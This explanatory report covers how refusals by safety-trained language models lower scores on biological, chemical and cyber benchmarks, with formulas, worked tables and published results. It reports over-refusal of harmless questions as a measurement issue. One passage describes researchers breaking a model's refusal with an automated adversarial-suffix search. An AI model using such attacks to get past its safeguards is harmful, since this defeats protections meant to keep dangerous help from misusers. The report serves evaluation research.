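# Refusal rates on hazardous-domain benchmarks and how much they lower scores

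## The benchmarks, and the ways a model can decline to answer

A hazardous-domain benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks testing knowledge or skill that could help someone cause serious biological, chemical or cyber harm. AI developers and outside evaluators, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, run these benchmarks on large language models before release. Most of these models have had safety training, which teaches them to decline dangerous requests. The usual scoring rule counts a declined question as a wrong answer, so the raw score can understate the model's knowledge. Score deflation is the number of percentage points by which refusals lower the raw score below what the model would have scored had it answered everything. This report covers how large score deflation is and when it occurs.

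### Why the scores matter

Benchmark scores influence decisions about release. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices create known, severe threats. No benchmark measures that directly, so the company compares models with human experts on related questions. For virology, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that 36 experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, rounded from the group's 78th-percentile score of 30.8%. Three other tests of laboratory knowledge have their own thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of a family of three models, scored 55.5% on the virology questions and exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests, after which OpenAI treated the whole family as High. That rating leads to safeguards. In June 2025 the technology site BGR quoted OpenAI as saying that it would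 not release a High model until it was confident it had sufficiently mitigated the risks.

Anthropic reached a similar decision with less certainty. According to Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the company switched on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model gave significant help towards such weapons. Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies, think a high score is hard to interpret, since building a weapon takes much more than answering questions. They regard a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, likewise argue that a model that scores low on their own test probably lacks the knowledge.

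Refusals most undermine the inference that a low score means missing knowledge, which fails if the model knew the answers but refused to give them. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals marked wrong and 83.8% with every refusal marked right. OpenAI's threshold on this test is 80%.

A score lowered by refusals realistically reflects what a criminal could get from a model only as long as the refusals hold. Li and colleagues took one biology question and one cybersecurity question and reworded them slightly so that the open model Yi-34B refused to answer. They then ran an automated search for extra text that would break the refusal, which succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. Two questions are a tiny sample, but they show why anyone who wants to know what a model could contribute after such an attack needs a score without refusals.

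### Five question sets

Five question sets recur in the published results. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) gives the current question counts for WMDP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, gives the question counts for recent releases of SecureBio's four tests, along with the human scores.

| Question set | Questions | Format | Reference score |
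|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) | 1,273 biology, 408 chemistry, 1,987 cybersecurity | Multiple choice, four options | 25% from guessing |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322 at launch; 279 in the July 2026 version, 107 of them without images | Multiple response, with an open-ended variant | Virologists: 22.1% at launch, 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 200 | Multiple response | 33%, above the median expert |
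| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 100 | Multiple response | 31%, above the median expert |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | 96 | Open-ended | 14%, above the mean of PhD-level biologists |

WMDP is the public benchmark of the five, and the only one that covers chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues originally described 4,157 questions; the current set has 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote them by imagining how an attacker might proceed and what they would need to know, from the history of bioweapons to the stages of a network intrusion. The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions test knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous material or a component of it, and experts removed whatever they judged sensitive. The 122 biology questions they removed became a private check. Two models scored about as well on them as on the public set, which supports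 using WMDP as a proxy. Ho and Berg are more critical, comparing many of the questions to a science quiz. In mid-2025 they already considered the benchmark largely saturated, with the best models close to the maximum score.

SecureBio built VCT to test something harder, the practical knowledge that virologists pick up at the bench. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing its author, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. OpenAI uses 350 questions from the same source, slightly more than remained in VCT after review.

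In the multiple-response format, a question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing hardly helps, because four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024. The format partly explains the low human scores, which look even worse because SecureBio gave experts questions from their own specialities. A model answers the whole set, so the human and model scores are based on somewhat different questions.

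MBCT and HPCT are designed like VCT but have no images. WCB requires free-form answers about rare, specialist knowledge, and graders check each answer against a list of points it must contain and errors it must avoid. All three are private, as SecureBio's *2025 in Review* notes, so outsiders depend on SecureBio and its partners for results.

The sets differ considerably in how dangerous their questions look. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio describes MBCT as covering the everyday methods of any molecular biology laboratory, such as cutting DNA with enzymes. HPCT's questions look the most dangerous, since they concern poxviruses, modified coronaviruses and other pathogens that an expert panel identified as especially worrying if misused. VCT falls between them because SecureBio left out both general laboratory methods and overtly hazardous material. WCB covers advanced biology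 as a whole. WMDP is harder to place because its questions are comparatively easy and the sensitive ones have been removed, but many still mention weapons or attacks outright. A safety-trained model may refuse them because of those words.

### How training produces a refusal

After pretraining, a model has learned to continue text but does not consistently decline requests. Developers add refusal behavior afterwards, and Reflection describes how it did this for its model Beam.

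In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. To make the examples, Reflection gave a model a written safety policy and a request, and had it produce several candidate answers with their reasoning. A second model discarded candidates that complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model then rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection trained on these examples without including the policy, so that the trained model would decline harmful requests without being shown the rules.

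In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to requests and a judge scores each response. On a harmful request, the model passes if it refuses or steers the conversation elsewhere, and fails if it answers. On a harmless request, the scoring is reversed. Reflection included harmless requests to discourage needless refusals, though it used five harmful requests for each harmless one. During this stage, the rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while the rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage, which merged the safety-trained model with a more capable one, undid about half of the rise in refusals of harmful requests and most of the drop in answers to harmless ones.

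Evaluators should worry about that spillover. A question about why a virus culture failed is legitimate science, but a weapon-maker might also ask it. It therefore lies close to the boundary that the training tries to draw, and small changes in the training can change whether the model refuses it. The training doesn't aim to delete what the model learned earlier. Li and colleagues also worked on unlearning, which does, and a low score would be correct for a model that had been successfully unlearned.

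### Open refusals, soft refusals and filters

If someone asks why a sourdough starter has stopped rising and the safeguards misclassify this as a question about growing dangerous microbes, three things can happen.

In an open refusal, the model writes that it cannot help, for example with cultivating microorganisms. Both the user and anyone counting refusals can see that it declined.

In a soft refusal, the model avoids answering without saying that it is declining. Asked what is wrong with a sourdough starter, for example, it might explain that living cultures depend on temperature and feeding, then recommend a baking class, without ever identifying the problem. OpenAI trains its models to do a deliberate version of this, which it calls a safe completion. It introduced the method across its GPT-5 models, and in September 2026 it listed better safe completions among the improvements in GPT-6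 Astra. Beam's training also rewards changing the subject as much as refusing outright. Soft refusals can therefore be what developers intended, but a benchmark will tend to record them as poor answers.

An API filter, a separate classifier run by the provider, can block a request before the model answers. For example, it might return an error message instead of baking advice because the request contains the word "culture". Some filters act later, such as those on GPT-5.6 Sol, which can stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

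Filters and trained refusals can be removed separately. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, but the model still refused some questions because of its training. Removing those refusals requires a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusal behaviour. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also calls such a version "railfree", and specifies that the provider's filters are off as well. SecureBio asks developers for this access as a matter of policy, so that it can assess what a model could do if someone got round the safeguards. Only the developer of a closed model can grant it, so most researchers test the version that refuses.

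Comparisons between models can be misleading if some refusal rates include blocks by filters and others don't. SecureBio has a separate set of 542 prompts, BioTIER, that tests whether models refuse what they should and answer the rest. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but only the GPT-5.4 figure included blocks by filters. SecureBio concluded that it could not determine from these results how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse once released.

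### How evaluators count refusals

The easiest way to detect refusals is to search replies for telltale phrases. Epifantsev and colleagues searched for wording such as "I cannot" and "I can't" in replies to open-ended versions of the WMDP questions. Phrase matching misses soft refusals almost by definition. It can also mistake an answer for a refusal, as with a reply that begins "I can't tell from the photograph, but the most likely cause is contamination".

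Multiple-choice questions need a different rule, and the choice of rule can determine the result in advance. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as its answer, so their procedure could never record a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues looked at the model's single most probable next word or symbol and counted a refusal whenever it was not one of the letters. This rule can detect refusals, but it would also count a model about to write "The answer is B" as refusing. Formatting can cause similar errors. Reflection found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and its software treated clear answers as missing until the team corrected for it. An evaluator who counted missing answers as refusals would have wrongly included these.

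A judge model, a second language model that classifies each reply, handles varied wording better, but its results depend on the definition of refusal it is given. For WCB, Reflection's judge counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly expressed unwillingness. SecureBio also counts replies that answer only in part and cite safety concerns. The broader definition should give a higher refusal rate on identical replies, so the two organisations' rates are not directly comparable.

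Some replies fit neither definition. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 say that it could not help, propose a safer alternative, and then work through the alternative in enough detail to solve the original problem. On one planning task, every run contained a refusal, but the model still earned points. In those runs the model gave more help than a plain refusal would but still held some back, so counting them as either plain refusals or full attempts misstates how much it helped.

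Blocks by an API filter can be hard to count, even though the provider normally returns an error code. Overloaded servers also return errors, and testing software that discards failed calls will drop the blocked questions from the total. If a filter stops an answer partway through, the remaining fragment can be mistaken for an ordinary bad answer.

Evaluators often don't count refusals. Reflection reports a refusal rate for WCB but none for MBCT, VCT or HPCT, where any reply that does not match the answer key is marked wrong. Readers of those three results therefore cannot distinguish refusals from incorrect answers.

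## How a refusal rate turns into lost points

A model that refuses a fifth of a test may lose twenty points or none, depending on how it would have answered. Four quantities are enough to work out the loss:

- *r*, the share of questions that the model refuses
- *a*, its accuracy on the questions it answers
- *b*, the accuracy it would have had on the questions it refuses
- *c*, the average credit that its refusals earn

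The raw score adds up what the model earns on answered and refused questions:

raw score = (1 − r)a + rc

If the model had answered everything, the refused questions would have earned *b* instead of *c*:

score without refusals = (1 − r)a + rb

Score deflation is the difference:

score deflation = r(b − c)

Accuracy on the answered questions cancels out, so it matters only as a clue to *b*.

On most question sets a refusal earns nothing, so *c* is 0 and the deflation is *rb*, which lies between 0 and *r*. A model that refuses 10% of the questions therefore loses at most 10 points. A raw score of 90% also means that the model refused at most 10% of the questions, because no refused question counts as correct. Refusals sometimes earn credit, as on some multi-step tasks. If they earn more than the model's answers would have, the deflation is negative.

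### What each kind of score assumes

Evaluators can measure *r*, *a* and *c*. They can't observe *b* in the same results, because it concerns questions the model didn't answer, so any score they report involves an assumption about *b*.

Using the raw score means assuming that the model would have got every refused question wrong (*b* = 0). On a four-option test, zero is almost certainly too low, because guessing alone gets about a quarter right. In the multiple-response format, guessing earns close to nothing, so a *b* of zero is possible, but it is an odd assumption for a model that gets half of the other questions right.

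The upper-bound score assumes that the model would have got every refused question right (*b* = 1). Nobody expects that, but the figure is useful as a ceiling. However, it rises with the refusal rate even if the model has learned nothing new. For a model that gets 60% of its answers right, raising the refusal rate from 5% to 40% would lift the upper-bound score from 62% to 76%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some biology tests. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training, not to new capability.

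The refusal-corrected score leaves out the refused questions, which assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest (*b* = *a*). When refusals earn nothing, it equals the raw score divided by 1 − *r*. Reflection ran Beam three times on WCB's 96 questions, which gave 288 responses. The published percentages correspond to 109 correct answers and 14 refusals, or a raw score of 37.9% and a refusal rate of 4.9%. Dividing 109 by the 274 responses that weren't refusals gives a refusal-corrected score of 39.8%. By this estimate, refusals lowered Beam's score by 1.9 points, and they can't have lowered it by more than 4.9. This small correction moved Beam from eighth to sixth among the 13 models in the comparison.

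The names of these scores are easy to confuse. OpenAI calls its upper-bound score "refusal-adjusted", while SecureBio calls scores that leave refusals out "refusal-corrected". The Astra card contains both for the same virology test, with a refusal-adjusted score of 63.11% from OpenAI and a refusal-corrected score of 57.8% from SecureBio. Applying SecureBio's method to OpenAI's results gives 60.2%, so the choice of method accounts for slightly more than half of the difference. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the model, which may explain some of the rest.

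### When refused questions differ from the others

The refusal-corrected score is exact only if *b* equals *a*. Otherwise it is off by *r*(*a* − *b*). A model that refuses 20% of a test and gets 60% of the rest right has a raw score of 48% and a refusal-corrected score of 60%. Without refusals, it would have scored 54% if it got 30% of the refused questions right, and 66% if it got 90% of them right.

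We have no reason to expect *b* to equal *a*, because safety training aims refusals at particular subjects, which may be harder than the rest of the test. Questions about handling a rare pathogen draw on experience that few people have and even fewer have written down. Developers may also have kept some of the relevant material out of the training data. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content in its training data, although it is unclear how much biology this removes. Both effects would make *b* lower than *a*.

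Refused questions can also be easier than the rest, for example when alarming words in a simple WMDP question trigger a refusal. *b* would also exceed *a* if a model tended to identify a question as dangerous only after working out the answer. This is one possible explanation for Claude Opus 4's refusals on HPCT, which the next section covers.

How hazardous a question looks is a poor guide to how hard it is. Library books cover the history of state weapons programmes, but most virologists may be unable to explain why a particular virus culture failed. A safety-trained model might well refuse the history question and attempt the virology question.

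Comparing models raises a further problem because, as Reflection points out, two refusal-corrected scores may cover different questions. Suppose two models would get the same questions right if they answered the whole test, but one of them refuses the hardest fifth. That model will have the higher refusal-corrected score. An evaluator can remove this advantage by comparing the models only on questions that both answered, but will then learn nothing about the other questions.

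### OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting test

The choice of assumption matters most when a score is close to a threshold. The clearest example is Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, a 60-question laboratory test that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored either 65% or 83.8% on it, depending on how refusals are treated. OpenAI has not published the questions.

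Each question has four options. The questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat and concentrate on things that are hard to look up, such as details known only within a field and fixes known only to people who have tried the protocol. The 80% threshold is the score human experts got when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. Pooling answers this way usually produces a higher score than a typical member of the group would get alone.

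If refusals and safe completions received no credit in the raw score, GPT-5.4's refusal rate is the gap between its two scores, 83.8 − 65 = 18.8%, or about 11 questions. Its accuracy on the other 81.2% was 65 ÷ 81.2, or about 80%. If it would have been equally accurate on the refused questions, refusals lowered its score by 18.8% × 80%, or about 15 points. They can't have lowered it by more than 18.8 points, even if some received credit, because the gap between the two scores is r(1 − c), which is the deflation when *b* is 1.

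The same calculation works for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63.33% raw and 90.00% with refusals counted as correct. Those figures correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so Astra refused 16 and got 38 of the other 44 right.

| Assumption about the refused questions | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong (raw score) | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| A quarter right, as from guessing | 69.7% | 70.0% |
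| Same accuracy as on the rest (refusal-corrected) | 80.05% | 86.4% |
| All right (upper bound) | 83.8% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 misses the 80% threshold by 15 points on its raw score and passes it by almost four on its upper-bound score. Its refusal-corrected score is so close to the threshold that rounding in the published figures could put it on either side. GPT-5.4 would have needed to get about 80% of its refused questions right to reach the threshold, while Astra would have needed only 10 of its 16.

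Which of the two models looks better depends on the assumption about refusals. Astra looks slightly worse than GPT-5.4 by raw score, but about six points better by the refusal-corrected or upper-bound score. The estimated deflation is 15 points for GPT-5.4 and 23 for Astra.

Other OpenAI models show the same sensitivity. In the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex also exceed 80% when refusals count as correct, but not when it "excludes" them. That could mean leaving the refused questions out of the total, but OpenAI probably means marking them wrong. In its later card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI again compares scores that exclude refusals, and gives GPT-5.5 Pro 81.67%, which is 49 questions out of 60. If that score counts refusals as wrong, GPT-5.5 Pro passes however its refusals are treated. The standard GPT-5.5 scored below 80% on this measure, so it does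 not pass under every assumption.

The GPT-5.6 models pass narrowly. With refusals counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Terra, the lower-cost alternative to Sol, scored 84.1%, the highest of the original three. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports 82.97% for a revised version of Luna, the fastest of the three, and a lower score for the other model updated that month. Terra's margin over the threshold is about two and a half questions, so it would fall short if its answers to three of the refused questions would have been wrong, and Luna would fall short with two. GPT-5.5 had scored higher than Terra, but OpenAI suggested that this could be noise on a test that may have become too easy to separate the best models.

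OpenAI says it reports both scores to avoid underestimating what its models can do. It calls the upper bound conservative, which is fair if releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards is a worse mistake than putting strict safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. The upper-bound score makes the second mistake more likely.

Astra's results on all four tests behind the High rating show how much the assumption matters. The refusal-corrected figures below are calculated from the raw and upper-bound scores, again assuming that refusals earned no points.

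| Test | Threshold | Raw | Refusal-corrected | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published protocols) | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

Refusals lowered Astra's score on every test, but they affect the verdict only on Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting. Astra may have lost 15 points to refusals on TroubleshootingBench, but this doesn't change the verdict because its raw score is already well above the threshold.

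One changed verdict could still affect the overall rating. Astra's upper-bound scores exceed three of the four thresholds, and its raw scores exceed two. In the August update, OpenAI mentions a majority rule for its tests of the Critical level, the level above High. If a similar rule applied to the High tests, the raw scores would leave Astra one test short of a majority. But OpenAI describes the High rating as precautionary and may not base it on a strict count of tests.

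### How precise a refusal-corrected score is

A 60-question test is small to begin with, and refusals make it smaller. The standard error of a refusal-corrected score measures how much the score would typically vary if the test had used a different sample of similar questions. For a test of *n* questions it is approximately

√( a(1 − a) ÷ (n(1 − r)) )

GPT-5.4's refusal-corrected score of 80% is based on about 49 answered questions, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 69% to 91%. Astra's score of 86.4%, based on 44 answers, has a range of about 76% to 97%. Both ranges include the threshold, and the six-point difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

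A score becomes less precise as refusals increase, modestly at first and then severely. On a 100-question test where a model gets 60% of its answers right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points with no refusals, 14 points if the model refuses half the questions, and 30 points if it refuses 90% of them, which leaves only ten answers.

Running the test again averages out variation in how a model responds to the same question, but it adds no new questions. Beam's 288 responses on WCB cover only 96 questions, so treating them as 288 separate questions would overstate the precision of the score. Neither repeated runs nor new questions reduce the uncertainty about *b*. When refusals score zero, the upper bound exceeds the raw score by *r*, regardless of the test's length.

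SecureBio ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.5 on ABLE, one of its task-based evaluations. According to OpenAI's summary, the model performed on par with released frontier models after a correction for refusals, but its high refusal rate limited the analysis.

### When a model gets several attempts

The formulas so far apply to scores that average over single attempts. Some tests instead give a model several tries at each task and count the task as solved if any try succeeds. In OpenAI's cyber range, a set of simulated networks that the model has to break into, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. How much refusals lower such a score depends on whether they are scattered across attempts or concentrated on the same tasks.

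Suppose that a model gets ten attempts at each task, and that each attempt it doesn't refuse has an independent 30% chance of success. If it never refuses, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so it solves about 97% of tasks. If it refuses half of all attempts at random, each attempt has a 15% chance of success, and it solves 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of tasks. If it instead always refuses half of the tasks and never refuses the others, it solves about 97% of one half and none of the other, or about 49% of all tasks.

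| Attempts per task | No refusals | Half of attempts refused at random | Half of tasks always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 66% | 39% | 33% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 49% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 93% | 50% |

With a single attempt, random and consistent refusals can't be told apart, because both give a 50% refusal rate and lower the score by 15 points, to 15%. With 16 attempts, random refusals lower the score by about 7 points and consistent refusals lower it by 50. For *k* attempts, a refusal rate of *r* and a success rate of *p* when the model doesn't refuse, random refusals give a score of 1 − (1 − (1 − *r*)*p*)ᵏ, which approaches 100% as *k* grows. Consistent refusals give (1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ), which never exceeds 1 − *r*.

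A user who can ask again will lose some time to random refusals but will usually get an answer. Consistent refusals are a real obstacle to that user and a source of error for the evaluator. In the cyber range, a scenario that a model refused all 16 times would count as a failure, just like one it tried and couldn't solve.

An evaluator can tell whether refusals are random by recording them for each task. A model that refused at random 50% of the time would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of refusing all ten attempts at a given task. If it refuses all ten attempts on half of the tasks, its refusals are clearly not random.

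Beam's results on a DNA-design test are a small example of how refusals affect scores. Reflection gave Beam three attempts to divide each of ten DNA sequences into shorter fragments suitable for reassembly. Beam completed 28 attempts, of which 23 passed and one was a refusal. Leaving out the refusal raises its success rate per attempt from 82.1% to 85.2%. Beam solved all ten tasks at least once, however, so the refusal did not lower its three-attempt score. If Beam had refused all three attempts at one sequence, that score would have dropped by ten points.

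## Refusals recorded on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions

Published refusal rates on fixed question sets range from zero to more than 90%. The low rates come mostly from open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, and the highest comes from Claude Opus 4 on questions about dangerous pathogens. Evaluators often publish either a raw score or a refusal-corrected score, but not both. The tables below include the missing score, calculated with the formulas from the previous section. These formulas assume that refusals earned no credit and that the model would have been as accurate on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered.

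### WMDP and Meta's private biology sets

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown by benchmark. Before releasing Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, Meta compared it with three other open-weight models on 13 question sets. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder never refused. CWM refused 0.12% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and no others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused questions on five sets.

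| Question set | gpt-oss-120b refusal rate | Raw score | Refusal-corrected score | Estimated deflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 0.45% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 0.3 points |
| WMDP biology | 0.63% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 0.5 points |
| WMDP chemistry | 1.72% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 1.3 points |
| BioKnowledge, single answer | 3.75% | 76.5% | 79.5% | 3.0 points |
| BioKnowledge, multiple response | 3.29% | 42.2% | 43.6% | 1.4 points |

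On WMDP, these rates amount to refusals on nine cybersecurity, eight biology and seven chemistry questions. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a provider's filter, so the model itself probably wrote all of these refusals. The appendix that lists the rates doesn't define a refusal, so it's unclear whether the rates include soft refusals.

Losses this small rarely change a comparison. On the cybersecurity questions, gpt-oss-120b came last, 2.2 points behind CWM and 9.1 behind Llama 4 Maverick. Getting all nine refused questions right would have raised its score by less than half a point. On chemistry, it would still have trailed Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 76.5%. The correction changes the order only on biology, because Llama 4 Maverick led there by just 0.1 points. Both biology scores have a 95% margin of error of almost two points, so neither order is good evidence that one model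 is better.

Other testing choices can affect scores more than refusals do at this level. Meta tried six system prompts, the general instructions that precede a question, on a subset of its biology questions. CWM's score on HPCT varied from 28.9% to 34.0% depending on the prompt. CWM refused no questions on the full HPCT, so refusals probably did not cause the five-point difference.

The low refusal rates on WMDP are also weak evidence of whether gpt-oss-120b would explain the same material in its own words. Epifantsev and colleagues found that models almost never refused WMDP questions in multiple-choice form, including questions they usually refused without the answer options. A later section covers that experiment.

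BioKnowledge is a private test that Meta developed with Frontier Design Group and outside experts. The experts listed the laboratory work an attacker would have to do, from obtaining a dangerous agent to growing, testing and storing it. They then substituted less dangerous related agents and wrote questions about hands-on technique and failed experiments. The test has 200 questions with a single right answer and 100 in the multiple-response format. Meta repeated its smaller question sets until it had at least 625 responses from each model. The published refusal rates are consistent with 30 refusals in 800 responses to the single-answer questions and 23 in 700 to the multiple-response questions.

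gpt-oss-120b refused the two kinds of BioKnowledge question at similar rates, but the refusals cost it about twice as many points on the single-answer questions. It got 79% of those right when it answered, compared with 44% of the multiple-response questions, so each refusal there was more likely to throw away a correct answer. It already led both sets, and the correction extends its lead over Llama 4 Maverick from 4.7 to 7.7 points on one and from 1.5 to 2.9 on the other.

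A question set's subject doesn't reliably predict refusals. Meta puts HPCT in the same high-risk category as BioKnowledge, yet gpt-oss-120b refused none of the HPCT questions. Perhaps some BioKnowledge questions describe steps towards an attack in words that trigger a refusal, while HPCT questions read like ordinary laboratory problems. Checking this would require the question texts, which are private.

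Meta reports conflicting refusal rates for a third private test, BioProtocol, which has 400 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. The main text puts gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate at 3–4% on both BioKnowledge and BioProtocol, but the appendix lists 0% for BioProtocol. gpt-oss-120b scored 50.3% on BioProtocol and Qwen3-Coder scored 51.0%. Correcting for a 3–4% refusal rate would raise gpt-oss-120b's score to about 52%, ahead of Qwen3-Coder, whereas a 0% rate would leave it behind. The margins of error are almost five points, however, so the two models are effectively tied in either case.

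None of this weakens Meta's conclusion that CWM adds little risk beyond that of existing open models. Refusals by existing models make them look less capable than they are, which makes a new model look more dangerous by comparison. Correcting for those refusals here puts CWM further behind the existing models. When the new model refuses more than the models it is compared with, as Reflection's Beam did on WCB, refusals make it look less dangerous by comparison.

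### World-Class Biology

Refusals lowered Beam's WCB score by only about two points. Its refusal rate of 4.9% was the second-highest among the 13 open-weight models that Reflection tested, so eleven of them can have lost no more than about five points each. Reflection judged Beam's biological risk partly by comparison with those models, so Beam's refusals could have made it look safer than its knowledge warranted. On WCB the effect was too small to matter. Even with every refusal counted as correct, Beam would have scored 42.8%, about five points below Kimi K3, which led with 47.9%.

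OpenAI's models have refused more often on the same test. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's API filters off, running each question set at least ten times. The model never refused on VCT or MBCT, where it scored 52.0% and 56.2%. On HPCT it scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the time. Refusals therefore had practically no effect on its scores on these three sets. On WCB, however, it refused 4.9% of the time.

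The refusal rate of zero recorded on VCT does not hold for every model and version of the test. GPT-6 Astra's raw and upper-bound scores on OpenAI's version are 7.3 points apart, so it refused about 7% of the questions if its refusals earned no points.

SecureBio compared the GPT-5.5 version with three earlier OpenAI models, each of which refused about 16% of WCB. The table also includes Beam, but its score isn't strictly comparable with the others because different organisations graded the answers.

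| Model on WCB | API filters | Refusal rate | Raw score | Refusal-corrected score | Estimated deflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | None (open weights) | 4.9% | 37.9% | 39.8% | 1.9 points |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | Off | 4.9% | 53.2% | 55.9% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Not stated | About 16% | About 47% | 56.2% | About 9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | Not stated | About 16% | About 48% | 57.2% | About 9 points |
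| GPT-5.2 Pro | Not stated | About 16% | About 53% | 63.2% | About 10 points |

SecureBio does not say whether GPT-5.5's 53.2% is raw or refusal-corrected. It ranks the score second among the frontier models it has tested, but also lists three models with higher refusal-corrected scores. Both statements can be true only if the ranking uses raw scores, so the table lists 53.2% as raw. GPT-5.2 Pro's raw score would then be almost the same as GPT-5.5's, and rounding in GPT-5.2 Pro's refusal rate could easily put that model in first place.

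The GPT-5.5 version roughly ties with GPT-5.2 Pro on raw score and beats GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 by five or six points. It has the lowest refusal-corrected score of the four OpenAI models, though it is only 0.3 points behind GPT-5.2. Whether GPT-5.4 would have outscored the GPT-5.5 version without refusals depends on how many of its refused questions each model would have got right. If that share were the same for both, GPT-5.4 would come out ahead when it exceeded 46%. GPT-5.4 got 57% of the questions it didn't refuse right, so it would lose its lead if the refused questions were moderately harder.

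Beam and GPT-5.5 have the same refusal rate in the table, but SecureBio may have used a broader definition of refusal than Reflection. If so, Beam's rate may be higher than GPT-5.5's under the same definition.

The fall from about 16% to 4.9% between OpenAI's models is also hard to interpret, because SecureBio doesn't state whether the filters were on for the earlier models' WCB runs. It counts filter blocks as refusals in its task-based tests, as it did for GPT-5.4 on BioTIER, so the 16% figures may include questions that never reached the model. If they do, some of the fall would come from removing the filter rather than from how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5.

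Providers can change their filters at any time without releasing a new model, so a recorded refusal rate is hard to reuse without the test date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one such change. During three months of work on BioTIER, Google added API-level refusals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by almost 30%.

### Models that refuse a third of a test or more

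Losses are far larger on HPCT and MBCT. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT, and Claude Opus 4 refused over half of MBCT and over 90% of HPCT. In all three cases, the refusal-corrected score was higher than that of the GPT-5.5 version, which refused almost nothing.

We can use those statements to put limits on the loss. On HPCT, Opus 4 answered less than 10% of the time, so its raw score was below 10%. Its accuracy when it did answer was above GPT-5.5's 64.7%. If it would have been as accurate on the questions it didn't answer, refusals lowered its score by more than 90% × 64.7%, or 58 points. The same calculation gives the other rows.

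| Model and test | Refusal rate | Raw score | Refusal-corrected score | Estimated deflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on HPCT | 35% | 42–65% | Above 64.7% | More than 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4 on MBCT | Over 50% | Below 50% | Above 56.2% | More than 28 points |
| Claude Opus 4 on HPCT | Over 90% | Below 10% | Above 64.7% | More than 58 points |

On HPCT, Opus 4 moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top when its score is corrected for refusals. Its raw score is less than a third of SecureBio's human reference score of 31%. Its corrected score is higher than that of GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who took the test. An evaluator who saw only the raw score might conclude that Opus 4 knew less about dangerous pathogens than a typical specialist, but the raw score is almost no evidence for that. On MBCT, Opus 4's raw score was also below the human reference of 33%, unless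 more than about two thirds of the answers it gave were correct.

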